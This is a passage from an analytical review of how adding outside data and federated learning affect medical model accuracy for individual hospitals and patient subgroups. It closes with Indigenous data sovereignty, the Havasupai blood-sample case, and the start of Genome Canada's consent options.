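Adding the same data often helped one group and hurt another. At hospital 458, data from any source raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but data from almost every source lowered it for "Other" patients. More data from the same hospital usually helped, but data from at least one other hospital typically helped more.

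They then tested three rules for choosing a source: the highest share of patients from the group, the most patients from the group, or the patients from the group most similar to the target hospital's, as measured by the score from the earlier study. None reliably predicted gains in accuracy with logistic regression or a method based on decision trees. With an LSTM, all three rules worked for Black patients but not for the other groups. This may be a chance result among many tests, but Black patients are also the largest minority in these data, so a real effect would be easiest to detect for them.

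Tan and colleagues repeated the work on MIMIC-IV, which contains records from the same Boston medical centre, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as three sources. They again report no significant correlation. However, their tables pair each group's share with another group's accuracy. For example, the accuracy changes listed beside the share of Asian patients are those that the main results give for Black patients.

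Pairing them correctly gives correlations between share and accuracy of about 0.8 for Asian patients, 0.5 for White, −0.1 for Hispanic, −0.3 for Black and −0.5 for "Other" patients. The correlations still show no consistent pattern, and each is based on only nine combinations of sources. The largest change for any group was a fall of 4.2 points for Black patients in urgent care. Only 17 Black patients had urgent admissions, so the fall is smaller than the effect of one more wrong prediction.

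### Mean discrepancy

One measure, mean discrepancy, did track accuracy. It is the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will have the outcome and the share that does. If 10 of 100 patients die and the model predicts 4 deaths, the discrepancy is 0.06.

The measure is closely tied to accuracy by definition. False alarms and missed cases cancel out in the discrepancy but add up in the error rate:

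- discrepancy = |false alarms − missed cases| / patients
- 1 − accuracy = (false alarms + missed cases) / patients

The discrepancy can therefore never exceed 1 − accuracy. If all 4 predicted deaths are correct, the model makes 6 errors, all missed deaths, and the discrepancy and 1 − accuracy are both 0.06. If it predicts 10 deaths and 5 of those patients survive, the discrepancy is zero even though the model makes 10 errors.

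Tan and colleagues found that a minority group's accuracy tended to rise when adding a source reduced the group's discrepancy. This fits the x-ray results, where adding a hospital with less disease did the most harm. A source with a very different outcome rate can shift predictions for everyone. Among eICU hospitals, Hospital 73 had a death rate of 1.9 percent, compared with 5 to 10 percent at others.

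But discrepancy and error rate are correlated partly because of how they are calculated. When nearly all of a model's errors are of one type, the two are almost equal. Chance errors among a few test patients also affect both.

The measure also saves little work as a selection rule. Tan and colleagues propose adding the source that most reduces the group's discrepancy. To apply this rule, a hospital has to train a model with each candidate source and test it on patients from the group whose outcomes it knows, and it could then compare the models' accuracies instead. Outcome rates would be more useful if hospitals could compare them before exchanging any records, but the study did not test that.

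### Adding calibration

A hospital can also calibrate predicted risks after training, adjusting them so that, for example, about 20 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent have the outcome. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which maps predicted risk to observed risk with a curve that never decreases. They fitted the curve on 200 extra patients from the same mix of sources as the training data.

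The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median and worst source for each group.

| Source | Black | Black, calibrated | "Other" | "Other", calibrated | White | White, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

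Tan and colleagues conclude that combining added data with calibration generally works best and improves the worst cases. The table fully supports this only for White patients. For the other two groups, calibration made the worst case worse, by almost ten points for "Other" patients. This is probably because all patients share one calibration curve. Where 5 percent of patients are "Other", only about 10 of the 200 calibration patients belong to that group, so the curve mostly fits patients from the other groups.

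They also conclude that choosing the right data matters more than calibration, but they base this on comparing the best source without calibration to the worst source with it. When the best of 12 sources is chosen after seeing the results, its lead is partly luck. The uncalibrated results for Black patients look much like what would happen if no source had any real effect and each measured change had a random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. In that case, the best of the 12 would still show an average gain of about 4 points, and the worst an equal loss.

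### What small groups can reveal

The failure of the three rules would matter more if the experiments could have detected a benefit. At hospital 458, where almost every source seemed to hurt "Other" patients, that group makes up about 21 of 400 test patients. Each of them is worth nearly 5 points of accuracy. The consistent decline is also less telling than it looks, because the same few patients may account for it each time. (Averaging over five folds, or divisions of the data, reduces the noise, but by how much depends on whether each fold tests different people.)

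If two models disagree on 10 percent of a group's patients, detecting a true 5-point difference in accuracy four times out of five would take about 300 test patients from that group. The test sets of 400 patients would contain between about 6 and 210 Black patients, depending on the hospital.

Other medical data have the same problem. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports confidence intervals for accuracy that are 21 points wide for White patients and 67 to 100 points wide for other groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) advises researchers to treat such groups as unresolved and to report the smallest effect their test could have detected.

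Another weakness of the similarity result is that Tan and colleagues tested for a correlation within each target hospital, which leaves about 12 points per test. With so few points, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be significant, so these tests would usually miss a correlation of 0.30, the strength that Shen and colleagues found across all pairs.

Even a precise null result would not show that representation is useless. When a hospital adds data from another hospital's Black patients, it increases the group's numbers, but the added data also reflect the other hospital's equipment, recording habits and outcome rates. Harm from these differences could cancel out the benefit of having more patients. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary how many of the group's members they add from a single source. The experiments do show that a hospital can't rely on a group's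 share or numbers alone to choose a partner.

### Evidence that a group's own data matter

Experiments that vary the mix within one dataset avoid much of that confusion. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled a group's loss as

σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ,

where n_g is the number of records from the group, n is the total number of records, and the other symbols are constants to estimate for each group. The first term falls only with the group's own data, while the second falls with anybody's. The last term is error that remains however much data there is. Some of it arises because similar patients have different outcomes, which only better features can reduce, as Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022) explain in *Data-IQ*.

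If p = 1 and the groups have the same σ, average loss over a 90–10 population is lowest when 25 percent of the records come from the smaller group. This matches the 75–25 split in the earlier example of younger and older patients. So an organiser who cares only about global performance may still want to oversample a minority.

Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of groups in five datasets while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. In photographs of skin lesions, average loss rose sharply when people aged 55 or over made up less than 20 percent of the training data. In a set of animal and vehicle photographs, it rose sharply when animals made up less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent. Between such extremes, the average hardly changed, though the losses of individual groups could still vary a lot.

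This makes the eICU results harder to interpret. Extra data should help a group most at hospitals that have very few patients from it, but those hospitals also have too few of these patients to measure the gain.

The fitted constants also differed between groups. In the skin data, younger patients benefited from older patients' records, but older patients gained almost nothing from the records of younger patients. Such estimates are too unstable for planning data collection with much confidence. The recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 book reviews ranged from almost zero to 82 percent across ten pilot samples of 5,000 reviews.

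More recent work helps explain why some groups need their own data and others do not. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, took trained models and trained them further on data in which a group's share ranged from 0 to 100 percent. For chest x-rays, the model did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any. For skin lesions, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10 percent lower when the further training included no images from that source.

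Their explanation depends on how the model represents its inputs. If it represents patients with the same diagnosis similarly whatever their group, then training on records from one group also helps it with the other. If it represents the groups separately, each needs its own examples. Alloula and colleagues prove that when two models differ only in the mix of data used to train their final layer, a group's accuracy can differ between them by at most twice the distance between the groups' representations, plus the difference in overall accuracy.

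In tests by Alloula and colleagues with two large radiology models, balancing the data by type of x-ray view or procedure raised group accuracy by two to three points. Balancing by gender or race had little effect. This could partly explain why adding more patients of one race did so little in the eICU experiments, while the choice of hospital mattered. But the dataset in the radiology tests stayed the same size, so each added patient displaced another, and Alloula and colleagues leave open what happens when the dataset grows. They also warn that people could misuse the result to justify not investing in data about marginalised groups.

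The racial and sex makeup of the training data does affect performance in some tasks. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* (2025) reports the best results for both Black and White patients when the training data had equal shares of each, although it tested only 32 matched pairs. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* (2026) reports that errors on brain scans were lower for whichever sex was over-represented in training, and that the gap grew with the imbalance.

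A model may need some data from a group without needing equal amounts from every group. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated accuracy for a simplified model with four groups and many possible mixes. Perfect balance gave 92.1 percent accuracy on a balanced test set, and a tenth of all the mixes reached at least 91.8 percent. They also derived which group's data to add next for the fastest improvement, which is often not the group that would bring the data closest to balance.

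A model's accuracy may also not show how uncertain its predictions are for a small group. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) calculated the expected precision of a model for kidney injury in intensive care. With 795 patients in the dataset, the 95 percent interval around one person's predicted risk would be 13 percentage points wide on average for White patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients. Halving these widths would take roughly four times as many patients, if the mix of patients stayed the same.

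Rare combinations of features require even more data. For a model of foot ulcers in people with diabetes, the usual minimum was 453 patients, but narrowing every patient's interval to 10 points would take 9,126 because of one uncommon combination of symptoms and history. Both calculations assume that all the patients come from the population the model is meant for, so a hospital that reaches such numbers by adding outside records may not get the same precision.

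## Hospital studies of which sites gain and which lose

A hospital can add another hospital's records to its own only if those records can leave that hospital. Where they can't, the hospitals can train a joint model instead. Several studies have compared such models with local ones on real patient records. Nearly all are retrospective simulations, in which researchers who already hold every hospital's records treat each hospital as a participant and run the training on their own computers. Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, cite a review of 612 studies, of which only 5.2 percent concerned clinical applications in practice.

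Several of these studies don't report for every site how the joint model compares with the hospital's own model on that hospital's held-out patients. Most of the studies use AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients.

### A loss at all five databases

Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, simulated joint training on 24,521 intensive-care patients. Before taking a patient off a ventilator, doctors usually lower in steps the pressure that the machine keeps in the lungs between breaths. The models used 24 hours of measurements to predict whether such a reduction would last. The researchers held back a fifth of each database's patients for testing, and these are the AUCs on those patients:

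| Database | Pressure reductions | Local | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (208 US hospitals) | 17,466 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 11,367 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Augsburg | 8,973 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| HiRID (Bern) | 126,539 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Amsterdam | 58,932 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The local model beat the federated one everywhere, so on accuracy alone all five would have done better to stay out. (The best local score doesn't belong to a single hospital, because the eICU model already pools 208 of them.)

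The likeliest culprit is the way the training combined models. These models were sets of decision trees built by boosting, where each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. Trees have no common list of parameters to average, so the organiser collected them:

1. Each database starts from the current joint set of trees and grows nine more on its own patients.
2. The organiser adds all 45 new trees to the joint set.
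3. It sends the enlarged set back for the next round.

A tree that corrects an error in Bern therefore also changes predictions in Boston, where the error may not exist. Every database also adds the same number of trees per round, although Bern supplied 57 percent of the pressure reductions and thus the same share of the data in pooled training.

The pooled model stayed within 0.01 of the local models at every database, so one model could serve all five about as well as their own models did. If their patients had needed incompatible predictions, pooling should have done harm too. Pooling may have worked partly because the trees could use missing values to separate the databases. Albumin, for example, was missing from 42 percent of the Boston entries and 99 percent of the eICU ones, a difference that a tree trained on one database can't learn. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues name several possible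 causes for the gap, including differences in size and record-keeping, and they tested only one federated set-up.

Pooling didn't raise any site's AUC either. Even Augsburg, the smallest database, had enough data for its local model to match the pooled one. With a fixed cut-off for predicting success, though, the pooled model did better at Augsburg, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.59 against 0.53 for the local model.

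The study's headline figures, 0.81 for pooled training and 0.74 for federated, exaggerate the gap because the first comes from one merged test set and the second is an average of five separate scores. The pooled model's average, calculated the same way, is 0.77. A merged test set can also be easier if the model can tell hospitals apart, because 46 percent of reductions lasted in Boston and only 18 percent in Bern.

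### Better than what?

In *Using machine learning methods to investigate the impact of comorbidities*, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted which adults admitted with COVID-19 would die within 30 days. They built a model on 2,156 patients at the Taipei branch of National Taiwan University Hospital, then trained it jointly with the Hsinchu and Yunlin branches, which had 1,925 patients between them.

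| Branch | Taipei's model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Taipei | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Hsinchu | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Yunlin | 0.81 | 0.90 |

This is a substantial loss for Taipei, where the chance that the model ranks a survivor above a patient who died rises from 4 to 10 percent.

Joint training gave the other two branches, Hsinchu and Yunlin, better results than Taipei's model did. Hsieh and colleagues do not report results for models that these branches trained on their own patients, so it is unclear whether joint training served them better than training alone.

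The size of Taipei's loss is also uncertain. Its original model caught 94 percent of deaths and correctly identified 80 percent of survivors. About 6.5 percent of the Taipei patients died. At that rate, deaths should make up roughly 25 percent of the patients the model flagged, but the paper reports 57 percent. The validation set therefore seems to have contained a much higher share of deaths than the cohort. Hsieh and colleagues added synthetic deaths to balance the training data. If some of these also ended up in the validation data, the starting score of 0.96 is too high and part of the measured loss isn't real.

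One hospital runs all three branches, so its managers could reasonably accept a worse model in Taipei in exchange for better ones elsewhere. They could also let Taipei keep its old model. An independent hospital in Taipei's position would have no such reason to use the joint model.

The choice of comparator matters even more in the Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative, in which 71 sites trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues report that the joint model was 33 percent better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target, and 23 percent better for the whole tumour. Neither figure shows that any site gained over its own model. Suppose the public model scores 60 at some hospital, the joint model 80 and the hospital's own model 85. The joint model is then 33 percent better than the public one, but the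 hospital would still do better with its own. A site with no model of its own may well have only the public one to use instead, but large hospitals usually have another option.

### Small sites and weak local models

The largest gains over local models come from a simulation with few images. Cina, Tuci and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation*, trained networks to find landmarks on spine x-rays from four European hospitals and calculated angles from them. For the tilt of the base of the spine, the average errors on each hospital's own test images, in degrees, were:

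| Hospital | Training images | Local | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 1,096 | 5.87 | 5.05 | 6.86 |
| Bordeaux | 861 | 6.51 | 4.87 | 6.55 |
| Madrid | 324 | 16.49 | 6.93 | 7.04 |
| Istanbul | 154 | 11.14 | 5.42 | 5.15 |

Federated averaging more than halved the error at the two small hospitals but reduced it by less than a degree at Barcelona, whose own model beat the pooled one. Hospitals with more images didn't always have better local models, since Madrid had twice as many images as Istanbul and a worse local model. But Istanbul's test set had only 18 images, and patients in the study averaged more than three images each, so its result is based on about five people.

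The local models may also have had a worse training schedule. They trained for at most 200 passes through the data, and their learning rate dropped after 50. In federated averaging, each hospital trained for 300 passes, and the rate dropped after 150. This difference could account for some of the gains, including the federated model's surprising lead over the pooled one in Barcelona and Bordeaux. Two more elaborate federated methods had larger average errors than plain averaging. Cina and colleagues attribute this partly to settings that are hard to tune.

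The gains are smaller when each site has more data. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) used 54,446 blood samples from 25 English donation centres to predict iron deficiency from routine blood counts. Their method gave each centre a personalised model and penalised parameters that strayed from the likely values learned jointly across centres.

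The average AUC rose from 0.845 with local models to 0.872 with personalised ones. Of the 25 centres, 24 improved, and the one that declined marginally had the best local model (0.898). Centres with weaker local models gained more, with a correlation of −0.74 between local score and gain. Part of that correlation is automatic because the gain is the personalised score minus the local score, so a centre whose local training happened to go badly will tend to show a large gain. The gap between regions also narrowed, with regional medians ranging from 0.759 to 0.876 for local models and from 0.844 to 0.909 for personalised ones.

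These results are good for the centres but provide little evidence about personalisation. The pooled model also averaged 0.872, so a single model served the centres equally well on average. That makes sense for blood donors in one trial, whose samples went through a common protocol. Hospitals that keep their records differently may not get the same result, and the study doesn't report how a federated model would have performed without adaptation.

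#### How much local data is enough?

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, looked at this directly. They turned 122,251 intensive-care stays at three US health systems into sequences of coded events, such as a test order or a transfer, and trained networks to predict the next event. Simple classifiers then used the network's summary of a patient's first 24 hours to predict 12 later outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. The average AUCs on each system's own held-out patients were:

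| Health system | Stays | Local | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 22,000 | 0.770 | 0.771 | 0.790 |
| Northwestern | 65,756 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.802 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess (Boston) | 34,495 | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.808 |

When the three sites used all their local data, none gained noticeably from federated training. Pooling helped a little, most at Chicago, which had the fewest stays. But Chicago could have gained more by training its own model for longer. With five passes through its data instead of one, and a few other refinements, its local model reached 0.801, and pooling added only 0.004 to that.

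Burkhart and colleagues then gave the local models less data. When a hospital system had very few training examples, a model trained jointly by the other two generally did better than its own. Local models became competitive after about 3,000 examples, around a fifth of Chicago's training data, though the point varied by site and measure. This pattern fits the sample-size threshold in Donahue and Kleinberg's theory, but the 3,000 figure depends on the outcomes, the type of model and how much the sites differ, so it won't necessarily apply to other projects.

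A new or small hospital could therefore start with a joint model and move to its own as its records accumulate, which is roughly what Burkhart and colleagues recommend. This is awkward for a consortium because new members depend on the members with the most data, who have the least reason to stay.

Süwer and colleagues' test of their software platform, FL-Net, provides limited evidence on which sites gain and which lose. They divided a public dataset of US diabetes patients into equal slices, treated each slice as a clinic, and used up to 50 of these clinics on one server to train a model to predict readmission within 30 days. Joint training beat isolated training on average, by a reported 0.041 with three clinics and 0.097 with 50. Because the slices were equal and the results were averaged, we can't tell how gains depend on a clinic's size or whether any clinic lost. The model also predicted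 poorly, with an AUC between about 0.53 and 0.60 at 26 clinics left out of training, and training on 50 clinics did no better than training on 10.

### Models that travel

A large hospital may gain nothing at home and still end up with a more widely useful model. Ren, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, simulated joint training between two University of Florida hospitals, with 79,850 operations in Gainesville and 28,636 in Jacksonville. They trained on earlier operations and tested on later ones. For predicting an intensive-care stay of over 48 hours from information available before surgery, the AUCs were:

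| Model | Gainesville patients | Jacksonville patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gainesville's own | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Jacksonville's own | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Federated | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Pooled | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Gainesville's own model performed as well as the federated model on Gainesville patients but much worse on Jacksonville patients, and missing data seems to be one reason. The code for the main procedure was missing from 5 percent of Gainesville's training cases and 36 percent of Jacksonville's. Among the Jacksonville patients whose predictions the federated model corrected, between 38 and 53 percent had no code, depending on the type of error. Joint training provided more of these cases to learn from than Gainesville's data alone.

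If Gainesville only wants predictions for its own patients, that improvement doesn't help it, and joining still takes staff time and carries some privacy risk. The improvement does matter if Gainesville wants to license the model or thinks its own record-keeping may get worse. It also matters to the university health system responsible for both hospitals. Where hospitals don't belong to the same system, those that benefit might have to pay the large one to take part.

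Ren and colleagues describe the federated model as comparable to the best local model, which holds for most of the nine complications they studied. At Jacksonville, switching from the local to the federated model lowered the score for long intensive-care stays from 0.89 to 0.87 and raised the score for wound complications from 0.68 to 0.71. The other seven scores changed by 0.01 or less. If the collaboration's rules allow it, a hospital could choose between the two models for each complication. Jacksonville, for example, could use the federated model for wounds and its own for intensive care.

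### How much each site counts

Gainesville's larger share of the data may have contributed to Jacksonville's loss. When Ren and colleagues discarded enough of Gainesville's cases to give the two hospitals equal numbers, Jacksonville's score for long intensive-care stays rose from 0.87 to 0.89, matching that of its local model, but performance in Gainesville fell markedly. The researchers advise against balancing hospitals this way and suggest that each hospital fine-tune the joint model instead.

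Giving hospitals equal influence worked better in a simulation where the data were more unevenly divided. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (Baykara, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) treated four public collections of brain recordings as hospitals. The shared model had to tell whether a two-second segment came from the hour before a seizure or from a normal period. One collection, CHB-MIT, supplied 77 percent of the segments. When each collection was weighted by its number of segments, the model was 89.0 percent accurate on CHB-MIT, but only 50.8 percent accurate on newborns in Helsinki and 50.6 percent on children in a US sleep study. Because the two classes were roughly balanced, the model did no better than guessing on those last two collections.

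Baykara and colleagues then had each hospital train on a random subset of the same size, redrawn for every pass, and gave the resulting models equal weight. Accuracy rose to 81.7 percent in Helsinki and 68.7 percent in the sleep study. Because the subsets keep changing, the largest hospital can contribute all its data over time, whereas Ren and colleagues discarded some of Gainesville's data.

The original weights were also hard to defend. Helsinki had 79 patients but only 6 percent of the segments, while CHB-MIT had 22 patients. To balance the two classes, the researchers had extracted overlapping segments, with overlaps of up to 95 percent at CHB-MIT, which inflated its count. An organiser who weights by "examples" should therefore check what counts as an example. The comparison is between two shared models, so it shows how much the weights matter to Helsinki but not whether Helsinki would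 do better with its own model.

### Training run between institutions

Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, ran joint training over the internet between university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig, with a coordinating server in Darmstadt. They trained models to mark different kinds of tissue on microscope slides of tumours. Hospital firewalls normally block incoming connections, so each hospital's computer connected outwards to a relay outside the firewalls, and nobody had to open a port. Training took almost 14 hours on breast-cancer slides and two and a half hours on colorectal slides. One hospital's Wi-Fi sometimes slowed to 30 megabits per second, which caused a temporary drop in performance during the colorectal run.

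The hospitals and the network were real, but the slides came from public datasets. In the colorectal test, the computers in Cologne and Essen used slides from Cologne, and the one in Leipzig used slides from Munich. The scores therefore don't measure how well the model would work on Leipzig's or Essen's own patients.

The figures are Dice scores, which measure how far the area marked by the model overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1. On the colorectal slides, the joint model averaged 0.754, with 0.822 in Cologne, 0.748 in Essen and 0.691 in Leipzig. Pooled training averaged 0.719, and local models also did worse than the joint one. Cologne and Essen each had only three training cases and one test case, and Leipzig had six and two. With so little data, almost any sharing should help, so we can't infer from these results how much a hospital with hundreds of cases would gain. The study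 is much more convincing as a demonstration that the connection works.

Babendererde and colleagues list earlier projects that also trained models across institutions, on breast density, heart scans and other images. In one project, which used breast-cancer tissue, the joint model outperformed every local model. In the study by Botta and colleagues, cancer registries also trained a model jointly.

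Larger networks are being built. Süwer and colleagues are installing FL-Net at ten hospitals in nine countries, with about 800,000 patients. Zhang and colleagues have installed their platform at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia and checked that its access rules work there. Full training across those sites still needs approvals. The gains at the 25 donation centres came from a simulation, not from this network.

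### Has a member left because of poor local performance?

None of the studies above describes a hospital leaving a consortium because the joint model performed badly on its patients. This is very weak evidence that hospitals don't leave for that reason, because no hospital can leave a simulation, and the German hospitals were training on slides that the researchers had assigned to them for a test.

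Dissatisfaction could also be hard to see from outside. A dissatisfied hospital might stay in the consortium and keep sending updates while letting its doctors use the local model. Or it might see results like those from the five intensive-care databases and never join, so there would be no departure to record.

FL-Net could eventually provide better evidence, because each hospital decides separately whether to approve each training run, and the system keeps a permanent record of which hospitals took part. But that record wouldn't show why a hospital refused. The platform that Zhang and colleagues built automatically excludes a site whose ethics approval has expired, so a hospital can drop out of training without anyone having judged the model. To link a departure to local performance, a consortium would have to record how the joint and local models scored on that hospital's patients before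 it left, and ask the hospital why it was leaving.

Accuracy may not decide whether a hospital takes part. Süwer and colleagues expect hospitals to join only if the benefits outweigh the costs of setting up and running the system. The benefits they list include funded equipment, payment for preparing data and rights to the resulting models. A hospital with a good local model might therefore stay for the funding, and a small hospital might leave because it can't spare the staff, even if it gains a lot of accuracy.

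## Cases and surveys of communities asked to share their data

Communities, unlike hospitals, may care less about accuracy and cost than about who is asking for their data and what happened after the last request. Much of the debate over these requests concerns genetics and Indigenous peoples, and both sides recognize the same gap in the existing data.

### The arguments for contributing and for refusing

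The argument for contributing is that a group missing from the data gets worse models, and only its own members can fill the gap. Tsosie (2023) reports in *Population Genomic Screening for Indigenous Communities and People* that Indigenous people make up under 1 percent of participants in genomic studies. Variant information specific to Indigenous people exists for only five medically actionable genes (those where doctors can act on a harmful variant).

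Suppose a laboratory finds an unfamiliar variant in a sick patient. If many healthy people of the same ancestry carry it, it is probably harmless, but the laboratory can check this only if its reference data include such people. A person who contributes may therefore be helping relatives as well as strangers. (As the hospital experiments showed, adding a group's data doesn't always improve its results, so each model still needs testing.)

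*Sharing Public Health Research Data* argues that sharing data avoids duplicated studies in poorer countries, where research money is scarce, and could help with diseases that affect the world's poorest people.

People who argue for refusing usually don't dispute any of this, but point to what happened to earlier data. Researchers collected or reused much of the genomic data on Indigenous peoples without informed consent or without returning any benefit, according to *Indigenous Data Sovereignty in Genomics and Human Genetics* (Halmai, Taitingfong and colleagues, 2025). *The Illusion of Inclusion* (Fox, 2020) discusses the money made from genetic data. In 2018 the genetic-testing company 23andMe sold the drug company GlaxoSmithKline access to a database covering about 5 million people for $300 million, or roughly $60 a person.

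Jabloner and Walker (2023), in *The Pitfalls of Genomic Data Diversity*, support recruiting a wider range of people but warn that in practice this often becomes "predatory inclusion". *Rethinking the genomic diversity problem* (2025) argues for rejecting inclusion altogether to defend Indigenous sovereignty. Tsosie's position is between the two. The gap in the data is real, but the obstacle to closing it is mistrust, which better recruitment won't fix.

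#### Benefit, reciprocity, redress and control

People who object to sharing may be making any of four claims, and a project can satisfy one while ignoring the rest.

Suppose a company offers a community a free diagnostic model, more accurate than any the community has now, in exchange for access to its records. If the model works on the community's patients, the company has met the claim to **benefit**. If the company then sells the model elsewhere and keeps all the income, the community can still object on grounds of **reciprocity**, because it helped make something valuable and got only part of the return.

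A share of the income would answer that objection. But if the company can reuse the records for a study the community would have refused, the community lacks **control**. And if a university misused the community's blood samples thirty years ago, the community has a claim to **redress** from the university, whether or not it accepts the company's offer.

The theory in earlier sections handles benefit well, since benefit is close to local performance, and it can represent reciprocity as a payment. Control is harder to represent, because participants in those models join whenever joining would leave them better off. A community that claims control may refuse even then, because it objects to someone else making the decision.

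### The Havasupai samples

The Havasupai are a tribe living in the Grand Canyon in Arizona, and more than half of their adults had type 2 diabetes. In 1989, members of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to help them understand why. Researchers had found a genetic link to diabetes in another tribe, so Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow. The tribal council authorised a study of diabetes in May 1990, and the researchers began taking blood the next month.

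Published accounts disagree about how many people gave samples and whether they gave written consent. *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that about 400 people gave samples between 1990 and 1994 and that all signed a form allowing research on "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* counts about 100 people in 1990 and about 130 from 1991 to 1994. It quotes the same wording but says that the researchers obtained no written informed consent and spoke only of diabetes. In both accounts, the people who gave blood thought it was for diabetes research.

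The researchers did not find the genetic link. They then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration history, and gave other researchers access. The tribe learned of this in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a member, attended a dissertation presentation where the samples came up. The tribe sued in 2004 and settled in April 2010 for money and the return of the samples.

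The university's ethics board had approved research on schizophrenia as well as diabetes, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. The form's phrase "behavioral disorders" could arguably cover schizophrenia, but hardly migration. The case was settled, so no trial decided whether the form was adequate. The tribe's members said they would have refused the schizophrenia research because mental illness was heavily stigmatized among them.

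The settlement provided redress, and the return of the samples gave the tribe control over their future use. But the settlement could not undo the studies, and the later research did not benefit the tribe.

This case is strong evidence that research approved by an ethics board can still seriously harm a community, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The tribe found out nine years after the last samples were taken, and only because a member was in the room, so similar cases may have gone unnoticed. But people retell this case because it was so bad, so it may not be typical.

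### Indigenous data sovereignty and federated learning

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to control data about their communities and lands. The OCAP and CARE principles describe what this right involves. OCAP, a Canadian First Nations framework, stands for ownership, control, access and possession. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Both make the community a party to the decision to share data, so an individual's consent may not be enough.

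*A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* includes a study that found 26 US tribes regulate research mainly through legislation and policy. The review also covers work arguing that open data conflicts with a community's sovereignty over its data. Anyone can reuse a file in a public database, so the community no longer decides how it is used. But *A call to action for an equitable global genomic system* argues that sovereignty can coexist with global collaboration if communities keep authority over their data.

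*Federated learning and Indigenous genomic data sovereignty* (Boscarino, Cartwright and colleagues, 2022) suggests that federated learning may allow secure data sharing with a community's consent. Open sharing takes decisions away from communities, while sharing nothing leaves them with models that may not work well for them. Two of the paper's four authors, Fox and Tsosie, have criticized how researchers have pursued inclusion. *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* goes further and describes federated learning as reversing "the colonial flow", because the algorithm travels to the data.

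#### What keeping data at home does and does not do

Federated learning leaves records with whoever already holds them, so it matters who that is. A university held the Havasupai samples. If it had used the resulting data in federated learning, the records would have stayed at the university, and the tribe would have had no more say in their use than before. If the tribe had held the records, it could have approved a study on diabetes and refused one on schizophrenia.

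Even when a community's records stay where they are, its protection comes from the power to refuse, since the location of the records does little by itself. The cancer registries that trained a regression jointly got the same result as if they had pooled their patients' records. A federated study could likewise estimate how common a stigmatised condition is in a tribe without any records leaving the tribe. A community that withdraws can stop the next round of training, but the organiser still has the model from earlier rounds.

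Federated learning also does not ensure that the model works for the community. A community with few records has little weight in the usual average, and extra privacy protection can make the model worse for unusual participants, as it did in the Reddit experiment. A community that cares about local performance would have to negotiate for it, for instance by requiring a test on its own patients and a personalised model if the shared one fails.

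The claim to reciprocity is just as open to question. *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* calls raw data the "wealth" that stays in its place of origin. But a company usually wants data to learn from them, and in federated learning the organiser receives the trained model. It could sell that model without paying the communities. Only an agreement about who owns and licenses the model would prevent this, and a community could ask for the same agreement in pooled training.

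Boscarino and colleagues are right that federated learning *may* help. It gives a community that holds its own records a practical way to enforce its decisions about access, but anything beyond that depends on the contract.

### Genome Canada's separate approach

The Canadian Precision Health Initiative is building a national database that will start with over 100,000 genomes. The funding body behind it handles Indigenous people's data separately, as it explains in Genome Canada's *Data from Indigenous Peoples in the Canadian Precision Health Initiative*. An Indigenous person who joins one of its studies has four options:

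| Option | Where the data go | Indigenous identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Project only | Stay with the local research team | Not shared nationally |
| National library | Pan-Canadian Genome Library | Removed |
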